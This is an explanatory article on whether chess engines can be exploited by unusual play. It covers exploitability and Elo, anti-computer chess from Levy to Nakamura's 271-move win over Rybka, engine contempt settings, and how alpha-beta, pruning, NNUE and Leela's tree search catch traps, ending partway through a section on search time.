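# Can chess engines be exploited by unusual play, and why don't grandmasters do it?

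## What would count as exploiting a chess engine?

A chess engine is a computer program that chooses moves in chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and within ten years programs on ordinary desktop computers had reached the same level. The best engines now reliably beat the best human players, who mostly use them for analysis. But engines still make mistakes, and anyone can download the strongest ones and spend as long as they like looking for errors. Could a person win by playing unusual moves that lead to positions the engine handles badly, without playing better chess in general?

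In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program that wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine, at settings well beyond human strength. The same program plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. No human now beats a top chess engine in a comparable way. A strict definition of "exploit" helps in explaining why, because people use the word for several quite different things.

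### How an engine picks a move

Every strong engine combines an evaluation with a search. The evaluation is a number that estimates which side stands better in a position, without looking ahead. The search runs through possible continuations, applies the evaluation at the end of each, and uses the results to score the current position. Programmers measure the depth of a search in plies, where one ply is a move by one side.

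Suppose White's queen can take a defended pawn. Right after the capture, White is a pawn up, so a simple evaluation favors White. Searching one ply deeper shows that Black can take the queen, and the engine then ranks the capture last. The search has corrected the evaluation error before the engine chooses a move.

Two families of engine dominate. Stockfish relies on speed. It evaluates positions with a small neural network, called NNUE, that an ordinary processor can run on an enormous number of positions per move. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero, with a much larger network trained on games the program played against itself. Leela examines far fewer positions than Stockfish but evaluates each more thoroughly. Both engines are free and open source, so an attacker can practice against an exact copy of the target.

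### Measuring strength

Chess players compare strength on the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts the average result. With D as a player's own rating minus the opponent's:

expected score = 1/(1+10^(-D/400))

A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. A player rated 200 points above the opponent should average 1/(1+10^(-0.5)), or about 0.76 per game. The official table of the International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2023) gives the same figure. The formula predicts only the average score, so a hundred games could produce 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins, 48 draws and no losses.

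The Elo formula is also only approximate. It predicts that a player with a 400-point lead will score 91%, but ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports that favourites with that lead scored 88.2% in 836 games. The more important limitation here is that a rating describes a player's average results against a pool of opponents. A single number per player can't also show how they would do against the opponent best able to beat them, which is what matters for an exploit.

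### Perfect play and the best response

Chess has no chance or hidden information, and its drawing rules prevent endless games, so either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Textbooks call this Zermelo's theorem, although Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, show that most modern versions only partly match Zermelo's own work. The result of perfect play by both sides is called the value of the game. Nobody has proved the value of chess, but most players expect it to be a draw.

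Now fix one player, say a particular version of Stockfish on particular hardware, and suppose it does not change between games. Its best response is whatever strategy does best against that one player. The strategy may be hopeless against everybody else. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define exploitability as the gap between two results, averaged over playing first and playing second:

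exploitability = value of the game − engine's score against its best response

A perfect player has an exploitability of zero, since even its best response cannot push it below the value of the game.

A superb chess engine can have the same exploitability as a program that resigns on move one. Assume that perfect play leads to a draw, worth ½, and that the engine always gives the same reply to the same moves and has one losing line with each colour. The best opponent against it plays those lines every time, so the engine scores 0 and its exploitability is ½. The program that resigns also scores 0, so its exploitability is ½ too. Timbers and colleagues make the same point by comparing a program that always resigns with an obviously better one that loses to one particularly clever line. They suggest measuring how hard the winning line is to find, for instance by how much training an opponent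 needs before it starts to win.

A chess engine could be imperfect and still have no losing line. Wang and colleagues take it as given that KataGo "must have weak spots", because optimal play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go, but chess leaves slightly more room for doubt. If chess is a draw with best play, an engine can play many second-best moves and still never lose, as long as none of them turns a drawn position into a lost one. It might also make losing mistakes only in positions that no opponent can reach against it. Nobody can check whether an engine has a losing line, because finding an exact best response to it would require working through the whole tree of possible games.

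There may well be some way to beat Stockfish, but knowing that is nearly useless to anyone who wants to do it. The winning line could be eighty moves long, with only one correct move at each turn and no pattern that a person could learn.

### From a misjudged position to an exploit

Arguments about engine weaknesses tend to slide between four claims:

1. The engine misjudges some position.
2. It plays a bad move there.
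3. An opponent can steer it there from the starting position.
4. An opponent can do so repeatedly.

Only the last claim describes an exploit, which is a repeatable way to beat the engine through a specific weakness without being the stronger player overall. The claims get harder to establish further down the list, and most published evidence about chess concerns those near the top.

Even people much weaker than a chess engine can easily show that it misjudges positions. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) gave Leela pairs of positions that must have the same value, such as a position and its mirror image with the colours swapped, or the positions before and after a forced move. If Leela's assessments of a pair differ widely, at least one must be wrong, so the researchers didn't need to know the right answer.

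Leela's assessments run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and Fluri and colleagues used a search of 400 positions for each one. Large disagreements were rare. On random boards without pawns, where rotating the board does not change the position's value, the assessment changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 cases. In another test, on 400,000 positions from a game database, they played the move Leela recommended, which should barely change the assessment. It changed by more than 0.5 in 0.03% of cases (about 120 positions). Stockfish also failed every type of check at least occasionally.

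An engine can greatly overestimate a position and still choose the right move, because it only has to rank that move first. Sometimes, though, it does choose the wrong move. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, the estimate fell to 0%, because White could now deliver mate. Leela is superhuman, but it made this blunder with a fairly small search. Raising the search limit from 400 positions to 3,200 cut the number of inconsistencies by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, so a player facing Leela at full strength should expect fewer such blunders.

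Getting an engine into a bad position is much harder than finding one in a database, because the engine chooses half the moves. Two other players reached the position with the rook move. To reach it against Leela, White would need a sequence of moves in which Leela would choose every Black move, and there may be no such sequence.

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added meaningless moves to Go positions and found that strong engines then played moves a beginner could see were bad. Wang and colleagues object that the altered record implies KataGo had just chosen a poor move. They point out that an attacker who could dictate the opponent's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Their own attacker can only make legal moves in a normal game. It can consult a copy of the engine but can't tamper with it,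 much like anyone with Stockfish on a laptop.

How serious a repeatable exploit is depends on what can be repeated. If an engine always answers the same moves in the same way, a player who has beaten it once can replay the game and win again. This only just meets the definition, since any change in the engine's replies, from a different opening choice or a little more thinking time, ends the exploit. A more serious exploit would be a method that survives such changes and that a person can adapt during the game. The Go attacks are of this kind. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a human expert could carry them out against newer KataGo networks, even after training meant to stop them.

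### Why a cycle matters

A player can beat an engine repeatedly just by being better at chess. Next year's Stockfish will presumably beat this year's, and nobody would call that an exploit. Wang and colleagues faced the same problem, since training KataGo for longer or letting it search deeper would also produce something that beats KataGo. Their test was to look for a cycle. Their adversary, a program trained only to beat KataGo, does beat it, but loses to a human amateur whom KataGo beats.

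*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) calls a game fully transitive if, whenever A is more likely than not to beat B and B is more likely than not to beat C, A is also more likely than not to beat C. Elo ratings assume this because they place everyone on a single line. The Go cycle violates that assumption. Winning 97% of its games against KataGo would put the adversary's rating about 600 points above KataGo's, which is itself far above any amateur's. The adversary should therefore crush amateurs, but it loses to them, so its wins over KataGo don't come from general strength.

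The clearest case would be a club player who used some scheme to win most games against Stockfish but kept losing to the same people at the club. A strong player with a trick would be a less clear case, but we could still compare their score with what their rating predicts. Someone rated 800 points below an engine is expected to score about 0.01 points per game. If that player averaged 0.3 over a long match without improving against anyone else, the extra points would have to come from something specific to the engine.

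Ordinary chess has cycles, in which styles of play beat one another in a circle. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, studied more than a billion human games played online and found that cycles were most common around ratings of 1300 to 1700, where most players are, and became rarer towards the top. This fits *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), which describes games of skill as having many such styles at middling levels and few as play approaches perfection.

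Chess engines may still be exploitable even though they are near the top of the skill range. KataGo is also near the top in Go, and it lost to a program trained only to beat it. People who play online are trying to beat whoever they meet, so their games include no such specialist. A shortage of cycles in those games, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, is therefore weak evidence about what a specialist could do.

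### Unusual play against people

Grandmasters do play odd moves on purpose, but usually to exploit another human. A professional prepares openings with an engine and memorises the results. The opponent may then choose a move that the engine ranks third or fourth, accepting a slightly worse position because the professional is unlikely to have memorised the reply. The engine's evaluation of that move may be correct. The move exploits the limits of the professional's memory and of their ability to calculate once the preparation runs out. Surprise doesn't help against an engine, which searches the new position as it would any other, so the human ends up with a worse position and no benefit.

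In a mixed case, a player might find a position that the engine evaluates wrongly, keep it secret, and use it against an opponent who trusted the engine's assessment. The engine's error would decide the game, but the loser would be a person, and the winner would still have no way to lure the engine itself into that position.

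## Has unusual play beaten chess engines before?

From the 1980s until about 2008, people beat strong chess programs with a style they called anti-computer chess. The human usually closed the position, avoided complications and waited. Many of the winners were also better at chess than the program, so their wins weren't strictly exploits. The clearest case came in 2008, when the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, in a game of 271 moves.

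### The recipe

David Levy, an international master (the title below grandmaster), bet in 1968 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, then the strongest program, 3½–1½. In 1984 he beat Cray Blitz, the world computer champion, 4–0. *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) describes his strategy against Cray Blitz as "do nothing but do it very well".

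The programs of that era rarely blundered within the depth of their search and never got tired. Müller and Schaeffer also list the weaknesses grandmasters found when they began studying the programs' games. Those weaknesses led to the usual anti-computer strategy of leaving the opening book, closing the position, and waiting.

An opening book is a library of published or pre-computed moves that the program plays without calculating. An early deviation from the book forced the program to calculate its own moves, and it might misjudge the resulting position.

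Closing the position means letting the two sides' pawns block each other, so that the pieces behind them have little contact and there is not much to calculate. A good plan might be to regroup several pieces behind the pawns and open the position at the right moment, many moves later. An eight-ply search would miss most of that plan. Frederic Friedel of ChessBase, the company that sells the engine Fritz, described the effect in IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005). In quiet positions Fritz would evaluate millions of possible outcomes, find several moves almost exactly equal, and often play a strange one because it scored "a millionth of a pawn better".

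Waiting worked because the program still had to move. It often made aggressive or weakening moves when it had no reason to, and since pawns can't move backwards, some of the damage was permanent. These small mistakes could add up to a lost game.

Programs also had trouble recognising permanent features of a position. Müller and Schaeffer give the example of a black bishop on h8, shut in by white pawns on f6, g5 and h4. The evaluation counts the bishop, but Black may never be able to use it. Nakamura later exploited much the same error with rooks.

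From 1986 to 1997 the Aegon tournaments in The Hague tested human play against programs on a larger scale. Equal numbers of humans and programs took part, and every game paired a human with a program. At first the humans were mostly local players, some of whom prided themselves on their anti-computer play. Müller and Schaeffer report that 16 humans beat 16 programs by 53–43 in 1988. Masters and grandmasters joined later, but the programs improved faster. The sides tied 114–114 in 1994 and the programs won the last three tournaments, although the final one was close (151½–148½) and the best human, Yona Kosashvili, won all six of his games. These totals combine the anti-computer specialists with everyone else, so they don't show how many points that style was worth.

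### Kasparov leaves the book

Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and played an updated version in 1997. In the third game of the 1997 match, he played the Mieses Opening, a one-square advance of the queen's pawn that grandmasters almost never use. He expected Deep Blue to handle the opening badly without its book of prepared moves.

That game ended in a draw, and Kasparov lost the match 3½–2½. He lost the second game in a Ruy López, one of the most heavily studied openings in chess, and the sixth after an early blunder, which he blamed on tiredness and his unhappiness with IBM's conduct. The odd openings didn't directly cause either loss, but the strategy took him away from the kind of chess he played best. He wrote that while playing anti-computer chess he was "also playing anti-Kasparov chess". He also thought this passive approach was too dangerous with Black, which ruled it out for half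 the games.

Deep Blue was also a difficult target because it was hard to prepare for. Kasparov complained that he couldn't study its recent games, and the rules allowed IBM's team to modify the program between games.

The result is also weaker evidence of Deep Blue's strength than people often assume. Vladimir Kramnik, who succeeded Kasparov as world champion, went through the 1997 games with Fritz running on a laptop. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, he recalls that Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten when the move depended on deep calculation, and usually chose a slightly better one when it depended on positional judgment. Kramnik remained convinced that Kasparov had been the stronger player and had lost his nerve.

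### Kramnik waits

Kramnik got much better conditions for his own eight-game match against Deep Fritz in Bahrain in October 2002. The developers froze the program beforehand and gave him a copy to practise against for several months. If a game went past move 56, he could adjourn until the next day and analyse the position overnight with his copy.

Kramnik won the second and third games with quiet play, building long-term advantages that Fritz's search didn't reach. He led 3–1 after four games, then blundered a piece in the fifth. In the sixth, still a point ahead and with the better position, he gave up a piece to attack, which led to the kind of fight that anti-computer players tried to avoid. Fritz found a sound defence and Kramnik resigned, although later analysis suggested that Fritz probably couldn't have forced a win. The last two games were draws, and the match finished 4–4.

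The quiet games show that a world champion with a copy of Fritz could steer it into positions it played badly. They don't show a weaker player could have, because Kramnik was at least Fritz's equal. His losses show how hard the method was to sustain, since one careless move could undo hours of patient play.

### The recipe stops winning

Kasparov drew two more matches in 2003, against Deep Junior and X3D Fritz. In October 2004, three programs beat three grandmasters 8½–3½ in Bilbao. In June 2005, Hydra, a chess machine that linked 64 computers, beat Michael Adams, the world's seventh-ranked player, 5½–½. That score corresponds to a rating lead of about 400 points, though six games are too few for a reliable estimate. Critics also said Adams had prepared less thoroughly than Kasparov or Kramnik.

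In 2005, a closed position could still trouble a program, but winning from one was difficult. In the same week as the Adams match, Rustam Kasimdzhanov of Uzbekistan played a single game against a free version of Fritz and got the closed position he wanted. IEEE Spectrum reports that the grandmaster Lev Alburt, who was in the audience, thought Kasimdzhanov would have had about an 80% chance of winning against another top grandmaster. But to win, Kasimdzhanov eventually had to open the position, which would give Fritz's pieces room to move. He seems to have done it too early. With under 3 minutes left against Fritz's 35, he repeated moves and took a draw.

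Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz in Bilbao that November, and nobody is known to have beaten a top program under normal tournament conditions since. Kramnik played Deep Fritz again in Bonn in late 2006. He received a copy in advance, although the final version had a newer opening book. He played anti-computer chess in the first five games, drawing four and losing the other when he overlooked a threat of mate in one. He needed to win the last game to level the match, so he switched to the sharp Sicilian Defence, and lost badly. Fritz won the match 4–2, and no major match between a human and a computer has followed.

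By then anti-computer play was mainly a way to draw. A human could win from a locked position only if the engine opened it at a bad moment.

### Nakamura against Rybka

Nakamura found a way to make that happen against Rybka on the Internet Chess Club, an online playing site. Each player had three minutes for the entire game, with no time added after each move. In *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, Copeland recalls watching the games live, though he warns that his memory is "slightly shaky".

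The game depended on the fifty-move rule. If each side makes fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move, a player can claim a draw. Any capture or pawn move restarts the count.

Rybka had White and opened with the Grob, a strange and poor first move that pushes the pawn in front of the king's knight two squares. Nakamura didn't try to punish it. He deliberately let Rybka advance its pawns and take space until the position was completely blocked.

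He then offered two exchange sacrifices, each giving up a rook for a bishop or knight. By the usual count, a rook is worth five pawns and a bishop or knight three, so accepting both put Rybka about four pawns further ahead. But rooks need open lines, and the locked pawns left none. Rybka's evaluation showed a large advantage that it couldn't use.

Neither side could make progress, and the game was nearing a draw under the fifty-move rule. Rybka avoided the draw with a pawn break, an advance that forces the locked pawns open. Copeland calls this a serious error. Rybka was also very short of time, and it missed a chance to save the game with a fortress, a defensive set-up the opponent can't break. Nakamura broke through, turned most of his pawns into bishops instead of queens for fun, and checkmated Rybka on move 271.

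Suppose an engine scores its locked position at +4 pawns and a draw at 0. Even if the +4 is wrong, the error does no damage while the engine can keep shuffling its pieces. Eventually, though, the search reaches the fifty-move draw and returns 0 for shuffling. A pawn break that loses a pawn might still score +3, so the engine plays it. This would be a good decision if the +4 were right. But if the locked position is really a draw and the break lets the opponent's pieces in, the engine has turned a draw into a loss.

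An engine can sometimes restart the fifty-move count without harming its own position. Mackenzie, a chess blogger, describes a 2004 game against Fritz 7, set to reduced strength, in which he was two exchanges behind but had blocked the position. Fritz, playing White, shuffled its pieces for 49 moves, pushed a pawn, shuffled for 48 more and pushed another. The pawn moves gave Mackenzie no winning chances, and the game was drawn on move 192. Fritz 9, a later version, analysed the position at full strength for fifteen minutes and still gave White an advantage of 2.6 pawns, although Mackenzie thought any human could see within seconds that White's rooks had no way in.

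Rybka had already lost a game to another engine because of this habit. In the fourth game of its 2007 match with Zappa, the Rybka operator offered a draw around move 100. Zappa had a fortress and no winning chances, but its operator declined. Doggers, who was standing beside the board, reports in *What a way to win* that Zappa's operator knew Rybka would soon give up a pawn to avoid a fifty-move draw. Rybka did, and Zappa won the game. It won the match 5½–4½, so a draw in that game would have tied the match. Because the operator predicted the mistake well before it happened, this game is stronger evidence of a real pattern than one blitz win.

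### How often did it work?

Copeland doesn't say how many games Nakamura lost or drew before this one, so we can't work out a success rate. The method does sound repeatable, though. Copeland remembers Nakamura and another master, Rustemov, scraping draws by closing the position and then finding ways to win "with trial and error", while the engine repeated its strategic mistakes from one game to the next.

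Players could also gain rating points by drawing with an engine. Mackenzie passes on a reader's account of Nakamura playing bullet chess, which gives each player about a minute, against a computer rated 3600 on the same site, where Nakamura was rated 3300. He would sacrifice material to reach a blockade and then draw under the fifty-move rule, even when he was a piece or two behind. The Elo formula predicts an average score of about 0.15 per game for a player rated 300 points below the opponent, so a draw, which scores 0.5, was more than three times his expected result.

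The speed of these games helped him. Three minutes over 271 moves is about two-thirds of a second per move. In a locked position, a human can shuffle pieces almost without thinking, while the engine uses up time searching. When the position opens, the engine may have too little time left for the calculation it is best at. With a tournament clock, Rybka would have had far more time to find the fortress after its bad pawn break.

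### Contempt, and what engine authors changed

Overestimating its position was enough to make Rybka play the pawn break, but many engines also have a separate setting for avoiding draws, called contempt. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Contempt Factor* defines it as an estimate of how much stronger or weaker the program is than its opponent, used as the program's score for a draw. In an example from Mediocre Chess' *Contempt factor*, a guide by an engine's developer, a draw scores −50 instead of 0, in hundredths of a pawn. The engine then accepts a draw only if it evaluates its position as more than half a pawn behind.

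This makes sense against a weaker opponent. An early draw wastes the stronger player's advantage, and accepting a slightly worse position leaves time to outplay the opponent later. But the reasoning can fail in a locked position, where the stronger player may have no way to use its extra skill. According to the wiki, avoiding fifty-move draws can be dangerous for strong programs.

Engine programmers disagreed about what to do. In *The importance of contempt*, a forum discussion by BubbaTough, Don and other programmers, the programmer of the engine Crafty said that some drawn positions still have plenty of play, while in others the only alternative to a draw is a loss. He had found no good way to tell them apart. Positions with locked pawns were especially hard, because a pawn break made to avoid the draw could let a better-placed opponent invade first. He was running a test of about 500,000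 games with contempt settings from −70 to +70, and zero was giving the best results so far. The programmer of another engine, Critter, called contempt a gamble and had switched it off altogether.

Don, who worked on the engine Komodo, kept its contempt at 5, or a twentieth of a pawn. He estimated that this lost Komodo one or two Elo points against equal opponents, but that the wrong setting could lose about 20 against a much weaker or stronger opponent. He also tried reducing contempt as the game went on, since a draw late in the game is usually a real draw, but had no success.

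Other developers made the setting adjustable. *Add experimental contempt factor* (Costalba, 2012) gave Stockfish an option to score repetitions and fifty-move draws below zero against weaker opponents, or above zero against stronger ones. Leela's developers (Lc0, 2023) recommend basing contempt on the players' rating difference when analysing a game that one side must win. So engine developers learned to adjust the bias against draws to suit the opponent, and never settled on removing it. This still leaves an engine exposed if it badly misjudges the position.

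Later in 2008, Rybka played the grandmaster Vadim Milov with a reduced value for the exchange, the material that Nakamura had sacrificed. This change probably wasn't a response to Nakamura. ChessBase's *The Milov vs Rybka handicap match* says it probably mattered only in the handicap games where Rybka gave Milov an exchange at the start. Rybka also used a contempt setting of 50 throughout the match.

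Fritz's developers had worked on its evaluation instead. Friedel told IEEE Spectrum that around early 2004 they began adding more "chess knowledge" to give the program direction in quiet positions. The new version favoured lines that brought its pieces to better squares, such as a knight to a central square defended by a pawn. Programmers had traditionally been wary of adding knowledge because it slows the search. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, used to joke that no amount of knowledge could make up for losing one move of depth. By 2005 Fritz was looking about 16 plies ahead, and the added knowledge didn't make it measurably weaker against rival programs.

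Mackenzie made a more specific suggestion, a routine that recognises completely blocked positions so that an engine with extra material can avoid them. He saw that this would be difficult because many positions are almost blocked, with one or two possible breaks that may or may not work, and a programmer would have to decide when the routine should take over. His own game against Fritz was like this. When he looked at it again, he found several ways for White to try to break through and wasn't sure whether any of them won.

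Kramnik thinks humans had no chance against the best programs by around 2010. People have still beaten engines in fast games since then, but under conditions that greatly weaken the engine. Illingworth, in *What is the '4-minute mile' of bullet chess?*, describes beating one that had only a tenth of a second per move. He also describes an unrated player who beat a bot by threatening a mate in four, which was just deeper than the bot could search in the time it had.

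## Why does search defeat most tricks?

The bot that lost to a mate in four would have avoided it with a little more thinking time, because a deeper search would have found the mate. Most traps fail against a full-strength engine for the same reason. A trap gives the opponent an immediate gain that leads to a larger loss later, and an engine that searches far enough to find the loss avoids the trap.

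### A bait on a small tree

Suppose an engine can take a pawn with its bishop on ply 1. The opponent can then push a pawn to cut off the bishop's retreat on ply 2, attack the bishop on ply 4, and capture it on ply 6. The engine also has a quiet move that keeps the position level. Its evaluation counts only material, with a pawn worth 1 and a bishop worth 3.

| Line | Score after 4 plies | Score after 6 plies |
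|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 0 | 0 |
| Take the pawn, opponent ignores the bishop | +1 | +1 |
| Take the pawn, opponent traps the bishop | +1 | −2 |

The search scores each move by the opponent's best reply, so the capture gets the lower of its two scores. That score is +1 in a four-ply search, so the engine takes the pawn, but it drops to −2 in a six-ply search, so the engine plays the quiet move instead.

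Alpha-beta search gets the same answer with less work. Suppose the six-ply search examines the quiet move first and scores it 0. It then examines the capture, tries the trapping reply, and gets −2. The capture can't be worth more than −2, because the opponent can choose that reply. This is already worse than the quiet move, so the search drops the capture without examining the opponent's other replies.

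Alpha-beta search is named after two numbers it tracks. Alpha is the score the engine can already guarantee through moves it has examined, and beta is the score the opponent can already hold it to. A line outside that range can't change the result. In *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, Marsland (1986) called alpha-beta the most reliable pruning method in popular use, and Stockfish still builds on it.

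### What the search costs

With 35 legal moves in every position, a full six-ply search ends in 35^6 positions, or about 1.8 billion. The number that alpha-beta pruning skips depends on the order in which it searches the moves. If it searches the trapping reply last, it has to search all the harmless replies first.

Now suppose it always tries the best move first. To prove that the engine can get at least the final score, the search needs one move at each of the engine's turns and all 35 replies at each of the opponent's, which makes 35^3 lines. To prove that the opponent can hold the engine to that score, it needs another 35^3 lines, with the roles swapped. One line belongs to both sets, so the total is:

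2 × 35^3 − 1 = 85,749

Good move ordering can cut a search from 1.8 billion positions to about 86,000. Chessbio's *alpha-beta pruning* gives the general rule that good ordering cuts the work from roughly b^d to about b^(d/2), where b is the number of moves per position and d is the depth. An engine can therefore search about twice as deep with the same effort.

No engine orders moves perfectly, but engines get fairly close by searching to depth one, then two, then three, and so on, each time starting with the best move from the previous search. They also try captures early, because a capture often refutes a bad move.

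### Why strangeness doesn't help

The engine generates replies from the rules of chess, whether or not people play them, so a reply that no grandmaster would consider is still one of the 35. The engine may search it late because it looks bad, but in plain alpha-beta this only slows the search.

The engine searches again on every turn, so a strange move can do immediate damage only if the engine made an earlier mistake because it missed that move when it was still several plies away. A bizarre first move can't do such damage because the engine hasn't yet made a mistake to exploit.

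An unusual move can still lead to a position that the engine evaluates incorrectly. Which positions these are depends on how its network was trained. The opponent's advantage then comes from the evaluation error, so an ordinary move leading to the same position would have worked just as well.

### The horizon effect

The four-ply search chose the bait because the decisive event lay beyond its depth, a problem called the horizon effect. The effect can also make an engine throw away material to postpone a loss. Say the bishop is already trapped and the engine's six-ply search shows its capture. The engine could offer a pawn that forces the opponent to respond, delaying the capture until ply 8. The search now shows the loss of one pawn instead of a bishop, so the engine gives up the pawn. The bishop is still trapped, and the engine may do the same thing again next turn.

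Stopping every line at a fixed depth causes a simpler problem, because the last move might be the first half of an exchange. Engines therefore run a quiescence search, which continues through captures until the position is quiet enough to evaluate.

In the bishop example, the quiescence search lets the engine see one ply further. A five-ply search ends with the opponent to move and the bishop under attack, so the quiescence search finds the capture and the engine declines the pawn. With a four-ply search, the engine still takes the pawn, because the line ends with the engine to move and no captures it needs to make, so the score stays at +1.

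Quiescence search is selective. *Quiescent Search* (sankethbk, 2026) walks through the code of one example. The search stops if the evaluation is already good enough. Otherwise, it tries captures at every ply but checks only on the first. It skips a capture if the value of the captured piece plus a safety margin wouldn't raise the score to alpha. The main search therefore has to find any refutation that begins with a quiet move, because the quiescence search won't try it.

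### What Stockfish skips

Plain alpha-beta always agrees with a full search to the same depth. Stockfish gives up that guarantee to search deeper. Stockfish's *General terms*, a glossary from its developers, lists several shortcuts:

- **Null-move pruning** asks what would happen if the side to move could pass. The University of Vermont's *The horizon problem* explains that the engine then searches less deeply, and if that side is still doing well enough to stop the search, it assumes a real move would do at least as well. The assumption fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes the position worse.
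- **Futility pruning** skips quiet moves when the evaluation is well below alpha, because a quiet move rarely improves a position much.
- **Late move pruning** drops the remaining quiet moves after the first few in the order.
- **Late move reductions** search unpromising moves to a smaller depth. If one turns out better than expected, the engine searches it again more deeply.

The engine also searches some moves deeper than usual. It does this for checks, for example, because they limit the opponent's replies and make the outcome easier to establish.

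These rules make an engine most likely to miss a refutation that starts with a quiet move with no obvious purpose. Engines search a sacrifice with check much more thoroughly. The bishop trap starts with a quiet pawn push by a player who has just lost a pawn, which is the kind of move that futility pruning and late move pruning discard near the end of a line.

Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of the developers' test results, shows roughly how much the engine skips. Stockfish 18 finished a depth-six search after 900 positions. Perfectly ordered alpha-beta would need about 16,000, even if every position had only the 20 moves available at the start of a game. By depth 49, Stockfish 18 had examined 433 million positions, so each extra ply multiplied the work by about 1.5 on average. With 35 moves per position, perfectly ordered alpha-beta would multiply it by about 6.

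A "depth 49" search doesn't rule out every trick within 49 plies. According to the glossary, this number has no simple connection to the depth actually searched. The engine searches some lines well beyond it and stops much earlier on others.

The shortcuts still make Stockfish much harder to trick, because it uses the time saved on hopeless lines to examine plausible ones. Developers check this by playing each proposed change against the existing version, which typically takes tens of thousands of games to measure the small differences, according to Stockfish's FAQ. But those tests measure average results between near-identical engines, so a shortcut that misses one winning idea in a million positions could pass easily, even if an opponent could learn to reach such a position.

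### A better evaluation shortens the search

A more accurate evaluation can substitute for many plies of search. In the bishop example, even an engine searching only two plies would have left the pawn alone if its evaluation had accounted for the trapped bishop.

Stockfish used to evaluate positions with hand-written rules for things like material, pawn structure and king safety. Version 12, in 2020, introduced NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". A chess move changes only a piece or two, so the engine can update most of the network's first calculation instead of starting again. When developers switched off this updating in a later version, speed fell from about 1.29 million to 0.70 million positions a second, and Stockfish lost about 68 Elo points.

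NNUE is slightly slower than the old rules but far more accurate. The developers compare versions in game pairs, where the engines play the same opening twice with colours swapped. Against Stockfish 11, Stockfish 12 typically won at least ten times as many pairs as it lost.

Stockfish 18 also corrects the network's evaluations as it searches, using a technique called "correction history." If the network repeatedly rates a certain kind of position higher than the search does, the engine can lower the scores of similar positions. The developers credit this and other refinements with better handling of stalemates and fortresses.

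The current release, Stockfish 19, came out in September 2026 and uses a single network for every position. Earlier versions, starting with 16.1, also used a second, smaller network. The developers say dropping it made the engine stronger in positions where the smaller network did badly.

### How Leela chooses what to examine

Leela uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds its tree one position at a time. On each visit, it starts from the current position and follows the most promising move at every step until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. Leela's neural network then produces a policy, which assigns each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates who will win. Leela uses that value to update the average value of each position along the line.

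At each step it follows the move with the highest total of two terms, Q + U, as Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) explain in *On the Road to Perfection*. In AlphaZero's basic version, the rule is:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions examined after the move, from the point of view of the player making it. P is the probability the policy assigns to the move, N is the number of visits to the current position, and n is the number of visits to the move. The constant c controls how much the search explores. A move with few visits gets a bonus proportional to P, so the search may take a very long time to visit a move with a low P.

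Suppose that, after the bishop has taken the pawn, the policy gives the trapping reply a probability of 0.001, and c is 2. The reply has no average yet, so the engine gives it a provisional value, say 0.2 below that of the opponent's natural reply. The natural reply soon has so many visits that its bonus is negligible. The trapping reply gets its first visit when its bonus, 2 × 0.001 × √N, exceeds 0.2, which happens after 10,000 visits to the position. With a probability of 0.0001, it takes a million visits.

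One visit may not be enough. If the value network doesn't recognise the trap, the reply's average stays 0.2 behind, and the first three visits cut its original bonus to a half, then a third, then a quarter. The reply gets its second visit after 40,000 visits to the position, and its tenth after a million. If the network recognises the trap on the first visit, the reply's average rises and the search quickly returns to that reply.

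Haque and colleagues measured how well search corrects a network's mistakes. They used chess endings with three or four pieces, for which databases of perfect play exist, and counted a mistake whenever Leela's move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Across about 20.7 million positions, a strong network made 47,586 mistakes when it chose moves by policy alone and 714 when it searched with 400 visits per move.

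A much weaker network made about 2.06 million mistakes on its own and 172,000 with the same search. Search cut its mistakes by a factor of 12, compared with 67 for the strong network. Even with search, the weak network did worse than the strong network without it. Search works by comparing evaluations, so it helps less when those evaluations are poor.

The remaining errors came from the longer wins and draws. In one position with four pieces, two king moves won and a third only drew, but Leela chose the third. The policy gave each move between 28% and 32%, so the search readily visited all three. The error came from the value network, which rated the drawing move highest. That move kept the best average for 6,000 visits, and Leela switched to a winning move only at about 12,000. This is slow for a four-piece position, although a full-strength Leela would normally search far more than that.

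The current release of Leela Chess Zero, *lc0 v0.32.1* from November 2025, still uses this kind of search by default. The previous release, *lc0 v0.32.0*, introduced an optional alternative that merges identical positions reached through different move orders, so the engine doesn't have to find the same refutation twice. According to a developers' update that Jung (2026) reposted in *Lc0 Status Update*, the team had improved the alternative but had not yet decided whether to make it the default.

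### More time, and no guarantee

Extra time helps the two kinds of search in different ways. Alpha-beta values a move by the opponent's best reply, so one solid refutation changes the score at once. MCTS averages the results of its visits to a move, so its score changes more slowly. Suppose a bait has averaged +0.3 over 10,000 visits and the alternative is worth 0. If the search then finds a refutation worth −0.9, it needs about 3,300 visits to the refutation before the bait's average drops below 0.

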